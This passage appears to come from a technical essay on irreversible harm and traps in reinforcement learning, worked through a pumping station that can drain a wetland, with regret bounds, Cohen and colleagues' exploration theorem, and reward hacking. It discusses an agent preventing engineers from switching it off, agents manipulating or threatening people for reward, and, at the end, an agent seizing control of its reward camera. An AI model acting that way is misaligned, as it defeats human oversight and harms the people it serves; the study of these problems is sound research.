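which is the harm formula of Richens and colleagues with W⁰ as the utility. The *harm event* is then the set of complete histories

H = { s₀a₁s₁…a_t s_t : d₁ + d₂ + … + d_t ≥ δ },

where δ is a threshold that keeps out trivial losses. No d_k is negative, so a history that enters H never leaves it, and later gains do not cancel the harm. The risk that a policy poses to people is the probability that its history ever enters H. With δ = 0.1 and doing nothing as the default, draining the wetland enters H on the first day in cases A to C, because d₁ = 0.8. The agent's reward appears nowhere in the definition.

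The two notions differ on omissions. Suppose a dam above the wetland is failing, and the agent can save the wetland only by acting today. If it does nothing, people end up in a trap, since W⁰ would have stayed at 1 under a better policy. But if the default is to do nothing, d_k is 0, so the agent's inaction doesn't count as harm. The default action never counts as harm, whatever follows from it, so if the default is to keep the pumps running as usual, none of the damage from doing so counts.

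The two versions also differ when an agent refuses to act. Suppose the agent closes a sluice on which people downstream depend and never reopens it. In the first version, W⁰ stays at 1 because a policy of opening the sluice exists, even though the agent will not follow it. The second version holds the agent's behaviour fixed and measures what people can attain by their own efforts, so the closed sluice is a trap for people if they cannot open it themselves. The first version measures damage to the world, and the second also measures how much people depend on the agent's cooperation.

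### Who loses from an irreversible change

With separate traps for the agent and for people, an irreversible change can fall into any of four classes.

| Who loses for good | Clear case | Agent's reward per day | People's value per day | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and people | B, draining | 0.5, then 0.1 | 1, then 0.2 | The agent's loss starts after 1,000 days |
| Agent only | D, switching off | 0.5, then 0 | 1, then 1 | Nobody else can run the station |
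| People only | A and C, draining | 0.5, then 0.6 or 0.5 | 1, then 0.2 | The owner compensates the people |
| Neither | The door that locks behind the agent | 0.5, then 0.5 | 1, then 1 | The agent scraps a spare sluice gate |

The hard case in the first row is the variant of case B in which the ground subsides after 1,000 days. A short-sighted agent drains the wetland there, even though the agent also loses in the long run.

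If nobody else can take over the station, people lose as well when the agent is switched off, and the case belongs in the first row. An agent could cause this situation by leaving no record of how the station works.

Compensation tests the idea of incommensurable loss. Suppose the owner pays the fishermen enough to bring their value back to 1. The case moves to the last row if u includes the payment, but stays where it was if u measures only what the wetland itself provides. The fishermen may sincerely accept the money and still think the wetland is irreplaceable. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough.

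Nobody is using the spare gate, but suppose there is a 5% chance that the main gate will one day fail beyond repair, and that without a spare the wetland would then dry out for good. Scrapping the spare lowers W⁰ from 1 to 0.96, although people have so far lost only an option. Whether this is harm depends on the threshold δ. The history stays out of H with δ = 0.1 but enters it with δ = 0.01.

### Serious harm that ends

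Like Q⁰, W⁰ ignores any loss that eventually stops, so an accident that cuts off a town's water for 30 years does not put the history into H. This weakness was tolerable for the agent because the theory lets it collect reward forever, but people have only one lifetime and cannot get those 30 years back. Sunstein observes that irreversibility often matters as one aspect of how serious a loss is. For example, pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill.

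W⁰ can miss even deaths, because u returns to its old level if other people move into the town. Counting each person separately solves this only over a finite time span, since everyone eventually dies and the long-run value of each life is zero whatever the agent does. One such measure is the best total that each person could still expect over, say, 80 years. Losing everything for 30 years then removes three-eighths of that total, and one person's gain no longer offsets another's loss. However, someone has to choose the time span, and harm to people not yet born needs a separate rule.

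### Harm in small steps

Suppose the agent drains the wetland a little each day instead of all at once, and each day's work permanently reduces what people can attain by 0.002. After 400 days people have lost 0.8, as much as in case B. A test for single steps with d_k of at least 0.01 would miss this loss, so the definition of H adds up the steps. If the default leaves the wetland alone and nothing is random, the sum is the total fall in W⁰ since the start, and with δ = 0.1 the history enters H on day 50.

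Adding up each agent's damage separately fails when several agents share the damage. Twenty stations that each destroy 0.04 together destroy 0.8, while each station's sum stays below δ = 0.1. The threshold would have to apply to the total damage to the wetland. Gradual change can also do no damage until a critical point. If the fish survive every fall in the water level except the last centimetre, only that centimetre lowers W⁰, and the sum is still zero on the day before the fish die.

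### Harm that leaves no trace in what the agent observes

In case C the agent earns 0.5 before and after draining. Suppose it also has no sensors outside the station, and that there are two possible worlds, one in which people fish in the wetland and one in which nobody has gone near it for years or ever will. Whatever the agent does, it observes the same things in both worlds, so it can never learn which one it is in. Draining enters H only in the first world, but the agent must act the same way in both. It can therefore protect the fishermen only if it would also keep the wetland in the world where nobody uses it. This resembles the "Heaven or Hell" problem, except that here the agent would still not know which world it was in after acting. Better sensors or a person who can see the wetland could help, and there are learning methods for rewards that the agent cannot observe.

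No sensor can show which of the two treatments is harmful, because when a patient dies after treatment 2, nobody can observe whether she would have recovered without it. The survival rates are the same for both treatments, however many patients the records cover. A doctor who knows that treatment 2 is poisonous to some people can tell the treatments apart, but that knowledge comes from understanding how the drug works. Richens and colleagues note that without a causal model of the drug, one can still calculate an upper limit on the harm. For both treatments that limit is 0.2, the full death rate after treatment, so an agent that relied on the limit alone would have no reason to prefer the harmless treatment.

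## When avoiding traps also prevents harm

In case B, draining the wetland harms people and also lowers the agent's reward, so an agent that loses little reward must be unlikely to drain it early on. The limit on that probability depends on how much reward the agent would lose by draining it. The bound derived here is new arithmetic on standard definitions, not a theorem from the literature.

### The shared-cost condition

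Take a period of T steps without discounting. After history *h*, let V*_t(h) and Q*_t(h, a) be the earlier V* and Q* as plain totals of reward from step *t* to the end of the period, which is T − t + 1 steps including the present one. Let p_t(h, a) be the probability that action *a* brings the history into the harm event H at step *t*, if it was not there already. The *shared-cost condition* holds with a constant Δ > 0 if, for every step, history and action,

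V*_t(h) − Q*_t(h, a) ≥ p_t(h, a) · Δ · (T − t + 1).

In words, an action that causes the harm with probability *p* lowers the agent's attainable reward by at least *p*Δ for each remaining step. (Δ is unrelated to δ, the threshold for harm in the definition of H.) Case B meets the condition with Δ = 0.4, because draining the wetland cuts the reward from 0.5 to 0.1 on every remaining day. An action with a 10% chance of draining it lowers the agent's attainable reward by 0.04 per remaining day.

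This is a strong assumption. A reward-optimal action loses nothing, so the left-hand side is zero and *p* must be zero too. The condition therefore implies that the reward-optimal policy never causes the harm. Assuming it means assuming that the agent's incentives point away from harming people, which is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, make a similar assumption. They define avoidable catastrophes as states that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy should rarely or never visit. The shared-cost condition also requires that any departure from the optimal policy lose a lot of reward if it risks harm. If the drained station gave a reward of 0.49 a day instead of 0.1, the best policy would still leave the wetland alone, and draining it would fit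 their definition. But an agent that drained it would lose only 0.01 a day, so it might do hardly any worse than one that didn't.

### From low regret to a limit on harm

The derivation starts from an identity for regret. Write ℓ_t for V*_t − Q*_t at the history and action that actually occur at step *t*. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) calls this quantity the suboptimality gap. On average, Q*_t equals the reward at step *t* plus the optimal value at the next step, so

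E[ℓ_t] = E[V*_t] − E[V*_{t+1}] − E[r_t].

When one adds this up over all T steps, each V* except the first cancels against its neighbour, and V* after the last step is zero. What remains is V*_1 minus the expected total reward, which is the regret:

regret = E[ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T].

Researchers call the general version of this identity the performance difference lemma. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) proves it with the same cancelling sum and cites Kakade and Langford (2002) as one of the first references for it. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) gives the version used here, in which every term compares an action with the best one, so no term is negative.

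Because no term is negative, good decisions later cannot cancel the loss from an earlier one. Suppose the agent's regret is at most R. The losses in the first half of the period then also add up to at most R on average. In that half, at least T/2 steps remain, so the shared-cost condition makes each loss at least p_t · Δ · T/2. A history can enter H only once, so the expected values of p_t add up to the probability that harm occurs in the first half. Therefore

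R ≥ (ΔT/2) · P(harm in the first half), or P(harm in the first half) ≤ 2R / (ΔT).

An agent can avoid causing harm without observing the harm or having any concept of it. It only has to lose little reward in an environment where harm greatly reduces reward.

The same argument works with discounting. Let ρ be how far the policy's discounted value at the start falls below the optimum, with values scaled so that a steady reward of 0.5 a day has value 0.5. If harm with probability *p* lowers the discounted value by at least *p*Δ, the chance of harm in the first *m* steps is at most ρ/(Δγ^m). With ρ = 0.02 and Δ = 0.4, an agent with γ = 0.999 has at most a 10% chance of draining the wetland in the first 692 days. With γ = 0.99, the 10% limit is guaranteed only for the first 68 days.

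Low regret is a separate premise, and an agent can fail to meet it even where harm lowers its reward. Lipton and colleagues found that deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate Q*, kept returning to catastrophic states on simple problems. Once the bad experiences drop out of the recent experience the network trains on, its estimates no longer discourage the agent from going back. The researchers also report that a large negative reward for the catastrophe does not solve the problem, for the same reason.

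### The pumping station over 10,000 days

Suppose an agent runs the station for T = 10,000 days with regret of at most R = 200. In case B, the chance that it drains the wetland in the first 5,000 days is at most 400/4,000 = 0.1. This limit is nearly the best possible, because an agent that drains the wetland on day 5,000 with probability 0.0999 has regret just below 200.

If the drained station pays 0.49 a day, then Δ = 0.01 and the bound is 400/100 = 4, which doesn't limit a probability. An agent that drains on the first day has a regret of 100, well within the guarantee. Over the same period, R would have to be 5 to bring the limit back down to 0.1. With a typical regret that grows like the square root of time, say 2√T (which is 200 after 10,000 days), the period would have to be 16 million days, or nearly 44,000 years.

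In case C, draining does not reduce the agent's reward. The condition fails for every positive Δ, and the agent's regret is zero whatever it does, so there is no bound even for a perfect learner.

Case A is worse, because the same guarantee now makes the agent likely to drain the wetland. Each day the wetland stays intact adds 0.1 to the agent's regret, so an agent that never drains it has a regret of 1,000. An agent with a regret of at most 200 must therefore drain it with a probability of at least 0.8. On average, the wetland stays intact for at most 2,000 days, and people lose at least 6,400 over the period. A better learner does more damage, since an agent with a regret of at most 20 drains the wetland with a probability of at least 0.98.

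The table gives the range of probabilities of draining for an agent whose regret is at most 200.

| Case | Agent's reward per day, before and after draining | Drains in first 5,000 days | Drains in all 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5, then 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| B with a small loss | 0.5, then 0.49 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| C | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| A | 0.5, then 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |

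In case D no people are harmed, but the same arithmetic applies to the agent's own loss. If the agent can stop the engineers from switching it off without losing reward, a regret of at most 200 limits the chance that it lets them do so in the first half to 400/5,000 = 0.08. A guarantee of low regret protects whatever keeps the agent's reward high, including the agent's own operation.

Some assumption has to connect the agent's reward with people's interests. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) contains a general theorem about agents that see one reward when a different one, the true reward, is what matters. If the two may differ in any way at all, every policy's worst-case regret, measured in true reward, is at least half that of the worst policy, which makes learning nearly pointless.

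An alternative to the shared-cost condition is to assume that the two rewards never differ by more than a constant *c* in any state. Some work on robust MDPs does this, according to *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on defining and reducing reward hacking (scoring well on the given reward while doing badly on the intended one). Under this assumption, an agent with regret R in its own reward over T days has regret of at most R + 2cT in the true one. If c = 0.01, that adds 200 over 10,000 days. This assumption covers every state, whereas the shared-cost condition concerns only actions that risk the harm.

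### Harm that comes late or in small steps

The bound covers only the first half because later harm adds less to the agent's regret. In case B, an agent that is certain to drain the wetland on day 9,501, when 500 days remain, can have a regret of exactly 200. Regret counts losses only through day 10,000, but people lose the wetland permanently.

Late harm can even be optimal. In the earlier variant of case B, draining gives the agent a reward of 0.6 a day for 1,000 days, after which the ground subsides and the reward falls to 0.1 a day. Over 10,000 days, the best policy drains the wetland on day 9,001, so that the subsidence comes just after the end. The shared-cost condition fails in the last part of this period. It still holds in the first half with Δ = 0.32, and the derivation uses only that half, so the chance of early draining is at most 0.125. If the whole period were 1,000 days, the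 best policy would drain at once.

Gradual harm causes a different difficulty. Suppose the agent drains the wetland in small daily steps as before, and each day's work permanently lowers the agent's daily reward by 0.001. With δ = 0.1, the history again enters H on the fiftieth day. That day's action lowers the agent's reward by only 0.001 per remaining day, so the condition holds only with Δ = 0.001, and the bound is 40. The work of the previous 49 days caused nearly all the loss.

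The remedy is to apply the condition to whole histories instead of single actions, so that the losses up to and including the step that enters H must add up to at least Δ(T − t + 1). The same proof works because regret already includes the sum of these losses. After fifty days of draining, the agent has lost at least 0.05 per remaining day, which gives a bound of 0.8. Destroying the whole wetland takes 400 days of draining, and in that case Δ is 0.4 and the bound is again 0.1.

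Many regret guarantees hold only with high probability. Suppose the limit of 200 holds with probability 0.99. In the other 1% of cases, the agent may earn nothing and fall short by as much as 5,000, which raises its expected regret by up to 50. The bound in case B then rises from 0.1 to about 0.125. Making the guarantee more reliable usually makes R larger, so a designer has to balance reliability against a small R.

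A stronger result holds for a single policy that isn't tuned to a particular period. Suppose its regret R(T) is sublinear and the condition holds with the same Δ for every T. Harm by day *m* lies in the first half of every period longer than 2*m*, so its probability is at most 2R(T)/(ΔT) for every such T. This bound goes to zero as T grows, so the probability of harm by day *m* is exactly zero. In case B, for example, an agent that drains on the first day with probability 0.001 has regret that grows by 0.0004 a day indefinitely.

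Such a policy is therefore perfectly safe in case B. But an agent that does not know its environment cannot have one, because if it can't tell case A from case B, never draining in B means never draining in A, where its regret then grows by 0.1 a day. Theorists can still prove sublinear bounds by letting the policy change with the period. In Kosoy's algorithm, which also relies on an advisor, the settings depend on the discount factor, so a more patient agent follows a different policy.

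### Regret against a weaker mentor

The derivation requires regret to be measured against the optimal policy. Regret against a mentor, as Plaut and colleagues define it, can be small even when the agent loses a great deal.

Suppose that in case B the engineer who serves as mentor runs the pumps at part power and never drains the wetland, earning 0.3 a day, or 3,000 over 10,000 days. An agent runs the pumps at full power for 5,000 days and earns 2,500, then drains the wetland and earns 0.1 a day for the other 5,000 days, which adds 500. It has also earned 3,000, so its regret against the engineer is zero, even though it was certain to destroy a wetland that the engineer would have kept. If the guarantee allowed a regret of 200, the agent could drain the wetland 500 days sooner.

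The shared-cost condition still holds here with Δ = 0.4. The proof breaks because the agent's early surplus pays for its later loss. Regret against the optimum equals regret against the mentor plus the mentor's own shortfall G, the reward by which the mentor falls short of the optimum over the period. The correct bound is therefore

P(harm in the first half) ≤ 2(R + G) / (ΔT).

With the part-power engineer, G = 2,000 and the bound is at least 1. An engineer who earned 0.48 a day would have G = 200, and with R = 200 the bound would be 0.2. The bound for this second engineer can never fall below 0.1, however closely the agent matches the engineer's earnings. A longer period does not remove the problem, because G grows in proportion to T. Copying the engineer's actions may well make an agent safer than its regret implies.

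The engineer's example is an instance of a general theorem. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the total of one and lowers the total of the other. The paper proves that, over the set of all policies in an MDP, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way, or if one of them gives every policy the same total. In the original case B, people's value is always exactly twice the agent's reward, so the rankings agree. Adding the option of part power breaks the agreement, because at part power the agent earns less while people lose nothing. An agent that drains after 5,100 days at full power earns 3,040, which is 40 more than the engineer, but people get 6,080 instead of 10,000.

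The theorem compares all pairs of policies, including poor ones. According to the paper, one might ignore hackability among low-reward policies, since a good learning algorithm would not end up with them. The shared-cost condition also depends on setting those policies aside. It gives no protection when two mediocre policies are compared, but with Δ = 0.4 every policy close enough to the optimum spares the wetland with high probability in the first half.

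Restricting the policies can also help. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of a second theorem from the 2022 paper. If the set of policies is finite and their visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line, then every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. But the theorem does not show that a reward function chosen for some other purpose will be such a partner. For example, the station's reward and people's value are hackable on the finite set containing the engineer, the agent that drains after 5,100 days and the best policy.

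### Where a regret bound can come from

The bound on harm is only as good as the bound on regret, which needs further assumptions in an environment with traps. For an agent that cannot tell case A from case B, the minimum regret of 0.08 a day adds up to 800 over 10,000 days, so a bound of 200 is impossible. With R = 800, the limit on early draining in case B rises to 0.4.

Standard theorems get small regret by assuming that the environment is communicating, which conflicts with the shared-cost condition. Suppose the agent's MDP covers only the station, not the wetland, and has diameter D. After any mistake, the agent can return to where it was in at most D steps on average and act optimally from there. Since rewards are at most 1, a single mistake reduces its total reward by at most about D + 1. The shared-cost condition requires an action that is certain to cause harm on the first day to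 reduce total reward by at least ΔT, so Δ can be at most (D + 1)/T. With D = 50 and T = 10,000, this limit is about 0.005. If Δ is at that limit and R = 200, the bound on harm is nearly 8.

More time does not help when the agent's loss is temporary. If draining the wetland shut the station for 30 days and the agent then earned 0.5 a day again, it would lose 15 whether 10,000 days or a million remained, so an agent with a regret of 200 could still drain the wetland with certainty.

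*REGAL* (2012) extends the theory to weakly communicating MDPs and replaces the diameter with a smaller quantity, the *bias span*. This is the most that a better starting state can add to the agent's total reward in the long run. The bound is meaningful only if the span is finite. In case B, starting with an intact wetland instead of a drained one adds 0.4 per day, which comes to 4,000 over 10,000 days and grows without limit as the period gets longer.

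*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) presents an algorithm that needs no prior knowledge and doesn't require the MDP as a whole to have a finite diameter. However, the algorithm only handles states that the agent can never reach, not traps it could enter. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but no play that starts from a solid wall produces it. For MDPs with several separate regions, the paper assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. This excludes the pumping station, where the agent can drain the wetland but can't then return to the starting state.

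Resetting the environment limits the agent's loss from a mistake to one episode, which also limits what we can infer about harm from its regret. In the proof of a lower bound, *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2019) writes regret as the expected number of times the algorithm takes each inferior action, multiplied by that action's gap. A limit on regret therefore limits how often the agent makes a serious mistake. Suppose the agent trains on a simulated station with episodes of 100 days. Draining a wetland on the first day of an episode adds 40 to its regret, so a regret of 200 leaves room for five drained wetlands. An algorithm that does well on all the problems the lower bound covers has to keep trying inferior actions, and the number of trials grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

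To have both a small regret and a large Δ, an agent needs prior knowledge or a mentor whose own shortfall is small. Plaut and colleagues also prove a result in the opposite direction for an agent with a mentor, showing that a guarantee against catastrophe implies low regret. The guarantee has to hold for every definition of catastrophe that meets their assumptions. They note that avoiding catastrophe in one particular MDP is generally not enough to earn high reward there. For example, an agent in case A that never touches the wetland does no harm but has a regret of 1,000.

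## Why thorough exploration reaches harms as well as traps

Low regret protects the wetland only if draining it lowers the agent's reward. In the best-known negative result about traps, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated. Their proof doesn't depend on destruction being bad for the agent, so the same conclusion holds for harms that the agent's reward ignores.

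### The theorem

The theorem concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in a very wide class of environments. The class contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, including ones that change without warning. No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, construct a partly random policy that is, provided that the effective horizon stays bounded. They call it Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Randomness helps because the probability of exploring can fall to zero while the agent still explores infinitely often. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t on day t never stops for good, though on average it explores about ten times in its first 10,000 days and fewer than five times in the next million.

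An *event* is a set of infinite histories. A *context* is a set of finite histories that a program can recognise, such as "the agent has not yet drained the wetland". An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there is a computable policy, a context, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that the context keeps recurring and, each time, following the policy for k steps would cause the event with probability above ε. Otherwise the event *becomes inaccessible*. In case C, draining is accessible as long as the wetland is intact, with k = 1 and any ε below 1.

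The theorem also needs the *No Heaven Assumption*, that no sequence of actions in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum of 1. The agent may still earn a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long as it does not earn nearly 1 on nearly every step of its effective horizon. The pumping station meets the assumption because no reward there exceeds 0.6.

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, happen or become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it requires the context to recur on a positive share of all steps. If the drain worked only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a weakly optimal agent could leave the wetland alone forever, but a strongly optimal one could not.

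### Trying everything

The proof depends on the *Try Everything Lemma*. Take any computable deterministic policy, any context that keeps recurring, and any number of steps m. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often start from that context and follow that policy for m steps in a row.

Suppose the station has a drain button, the true environment is case C, and the agent only ever presses the button twice. (Once the wetland is dry, pressing it again does nothing.) A second environment is identical to case C until the third press, after which it gives a reward of 1 a day forever. A program can compute this environment, so strong asymptotic optimality requires the agent to do well in it too. The agent never presses a third time, so it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second one it earns 0.5 a day forever, although one more press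 would bring it 1 a day. The gap between its value and the optimal value never closes, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any other finite number of presses, including none.

The proof for longer plans uses induction. Suppose the lemma holds for plans of m − 1 steps, but the agent completes some m-step plan only twice. It still completes the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, so it is one step away from a third completion infinitely often. In an environment that gives a reward of 1 forever after the third completion, the agent passes up that step every time, and each time its value is at least some fixed amount below the optimum.

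The No Heaven Assumption guarantees this shortfall. An agent that already earned nearly 1 on every step would lose almost nothing by ignoring the imagined environment, so it could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues mention that designers could arrange this by giving the agent near-maximal rewards for ever and building it to recognise that they had decided to do so, but this would basically freeze its policy. Inq, Thompson sampling and BayesExp (an agent that explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough) would keep exploring even then, and all three satisfy the lemma with or without the assumption.

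One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether a jump from a great enough height would let him fly. It bothered him that he might constantly be missing a huge opportunity, but he thought it very unlikely and never tried, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually jump.

The theorem follows from the lemma. If E stays accessible, the agent infinitely often runs the policy that can cause E, each time for the required k steps. Among runs that don't overlap, each fails to cause E with probability at most 1 − ε, so the probability that E has not happened after N of them is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.01, this bound is about 37% after 100 runs and 0.004% after 1,000, and it goes to zero as N grows.

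### Harm that costs the agent nothing

The proof uses reward only in the imagined environments, where one more try brings a reward of 1 forever. E's real effect on the agent's reward does not matter, so E can be a harm event. In cases A, B and C, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is certain to drain the wetland unless draining becomes inaccessible first. The limit on early draining in case B does not carry over in the same way, because it depended on the shared-cost condition.

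The theorem applies even if nobody writes down what counts as harm. In a footnote, Cohen and colleagues define destruction by a person's judgement. They treat the person's brain as a probability distribution over answers, and let E contain every history in which, at some point, the person would say with probability above 0.9, given the record so far, that the agent seems to have been destroyed. If the person is asked instead whether the agent has done anyone lasting harm, E becomes a harm event.

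The person in this definition judges only from the agent's record, whereas H also depends on what the agent does not observe. The difference matters when the harm leaves no trace in that record. The proof still works, however, if a single action has a probability of at least ε of doing the harm each time the agent takes it in some recurring context, whatever has happened outside the agent's view. By the lemma, the agent takes that action infinitely often. In case C without outside sensors, the agent therefore drains the wetland whether or not people fish there.

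### When the harm becomes inaccessible

The alternative to the agent's destruction is also bad. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach any state in which it is destroyed. They grant that the word does not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot without that ability has lost much ordinary capacity, since even a pen gives people the means to destroy themselves.

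When an outcome would harm others, they can benefit if it becomes inaccessible to the agent. If engineers weld the drain shut, the agent can no longer drain the wetland but keeps all its other abilities, and the wetland is protected. However, draining also becomes inaccessible if a drought dries out the wetland first or another station drains it, and then people lose as much as if the agent had drained it.

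The theorem also covers welcome events. Suppose the agent itself can weld the drain shut. Draining the wetland and welding the drain are both accessible until the agent does one of them, which rules out the other. If the agent is equally likely to try either one first, the wetland survives with probability one half.

An inaccessible event can still happen. Suppose engineers keep strengthening a lock on the drain, so that an attempt to force it on day t succeeds with probability 1/(t + 1)². These probabilities eventually fall below any fixed ε, so draining counts as inaccessible. Yet an agent that tries every day from day 1 has a 50% chance of draining the wetland at some point. The definition of access also excludes opportunities that never recur. If the drain works only during one week of maintenance, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent drains the wetland that week.

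### No date for the harm

Asymptotic optimality restricts only what happens in the limit. With geometric discounting, an agent that does nothing for a thousand years and then runs Inq is still strongly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not imply that harm is likely within any given period. Learning theory commonly uses a stronger guarantee, a bound on how long an agent takes to become near-optimal with high probability, which grows only moderately as the required accuracy rises. Leike notes that such guarantees are impossible in general environments.

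An exploring agent can take an extremely long time to cause a harm that it is certain to cause eventually. Suppose an agent drains an intact wetland on day t with probability 0.01/t. It will eventually drain the wetland with probability 1, but the wetland has a 91% chance of surviving the first 10,000 days, and that chance falls to 50% only after about 7 × 10^29 days. If engineers weld the drain shut after day 30, there is about a 4% chance that the agent has already drained the wetland.

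Actual agents can reach traps much faster. Cohen and colleagues ran Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling in a simulated 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three explored until they fell into traps.

### How broad the class has to be

The online post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal* presents the paper and was written by one of its authors. A commenter objects that the class of environments includes universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and argues that people can act optimally without such exhaustive exploration because they know this will not happen. The author replies that people are only pretty sure of it, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty also force a choice between giving up knowledge and destroying oneself.

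The wetland example supports the author's reply. Suppose the agent considers only cases A and B possible. To be asymptotically optimal in case A, it must drain the wetland with probability 1, because otherwise its value stays 0.1 below the optimum. Since it cannot tell the two cases apart until it drains, it is certain to drain in case B too. It also drains the wetland if the world is case C, which it never considered. Two ordinary possibilities are enough to make the agent drain the wetland, provided that draining slightly raises its reward in one of them. The broad class of environments extends the result to every event. An agent that could rule out every environment in which draining raises its reward could leave the wetland alone forever and still be asymptotically optimal.

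An Alignment Newsletter summary in the comments argues that an agent with a good model of the world can explore where it is unsure of the result but confident that nothing will go permanently wrong, much as people try new foods without expecting to be poisoned. Such an agent is not asymptotically optimal in the broad class, so the theorem does not apply to it. But the agent protects other people only if its model covers lasting harm to them.

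### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The theorem does not apply to AIXI either, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal. It maximises expected reward according to its beliefs, so it explores only when it expects to gain from exploring. Leike recounts a proof by Orseau that, in some environments, such an agent's value eventually stays exactly 1/2 below the optimum. Orseau named this the "good enough effect" because the agent settles for its current strategy.

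Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to the rewards of 1 starting at step i, for each i ≥ 0. Its discount factor is 0.9.

At step 0, the probability that action 1 already pays is 1/4. Trying it once, and returning to action 0 if it fails, is worth

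0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying, so the agent must explore early on. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Another try at any later step is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

so the agent never tries again. If action 1 starts to pay at step 101, the agent misses half the available reward for ever. The same calculation rules out another try after a failure at step 9 or later, which means that if action 1 never pays, the agent tries it at most ten times.

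Suppose each use of action 1 also has a 1% chance of doing people lasting harm. If action 1 never gives a reward, the Bayesian agent has at most a 9.6% chance of causing the harm, while a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is certain to cause it eventually. But if action 1 gives a reward on one of the early tries, the Bayesian agent takes it on every step from then on and is also certain to cause the harm eventually. The Bayesian agent stops or continues based on its own reward, so people are safe only when the harmful action happens to go unrewarded.

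Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's behaviour reasonable given their theorem. Wei Dai asked under the post why they did not then recommend Bayesian optimality. The author answered that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, or initial beliefs, and that almost every policy is optimal for some prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies an extreme kind, the *dogmatic prior*, under which AIXI can get stuck on any slot machine that pays something on average. Leike explains that such a prior gives a high probability to environments where any departure from a chosen policy leads to a reward of 0 for ever. At the pumping station, a prior dogmatic about leaving the wetland alone would protect it, but one dogmatic about draining it would make the agent drain it on the first day.

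One could instead fix AIXI's failure to learn. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a good exploration method, such as Thompson sampling, alleviates the problem. But Thompson sampling satisfies the Try Everything Lemma, so an agent that relied on it would eventually drain the wetland in case C unless something first removed its access to the drain.

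## Does harming people usually cost the agent?

Low regret limits harm only under the shared-cost condition, so it matters whether that condition tends to hold without special effort. There are informal reasons to think it does, each sometimes true but none reliable enough to replace deliberate design. People maintain the agent, supply its power and give it its reward. They punish or switch off machines that hurt them, and a large enough catastrophe would destroy the agent along with everyone else.

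### Depending on people

Suppose the pumping station in case A needs a mechanic every week, and the mechanic lives on fish from the wetland. If the agent drains the wetland, the mechanic moves away, the pumps stop, and the agent's reward falls to 0. The shared-cost condition then holds with Δ = 0.5, even though draining would otherwise increase the agent's reward.

This protects the wetland only because the person who fishes there also repairs the pumps. If the mechanic lives elsewhere, the agent loses nothing when the fishermen leave. The protection also lasts only as long as the agent needs the mechanic. Once the owner installs pumps that run for decades without repair, the agent again gets 0.6 a day from draining, although nobody has changed the reward.

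Even an agent that depends on people for all of its reward may gain by controlling or harming them instead of treating them well. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recalls Hutter's 2005 warning that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from people, might increase its reward by manipulating or threatening them. In 2001, Hibbard had proposed that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language and use it as reinforcement. He later accepted that such an agent might alter people so that they express more happiness.

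### Reward without the people who give it

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would secure its reward without the people who provide it. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truthfully reports how good the state of the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as its reward. The box removes the problem of measuring what people want, so anything that goes wrong has another cause.

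Two models explain everything the agent has observed. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box. In the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera records. The agent can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera records.

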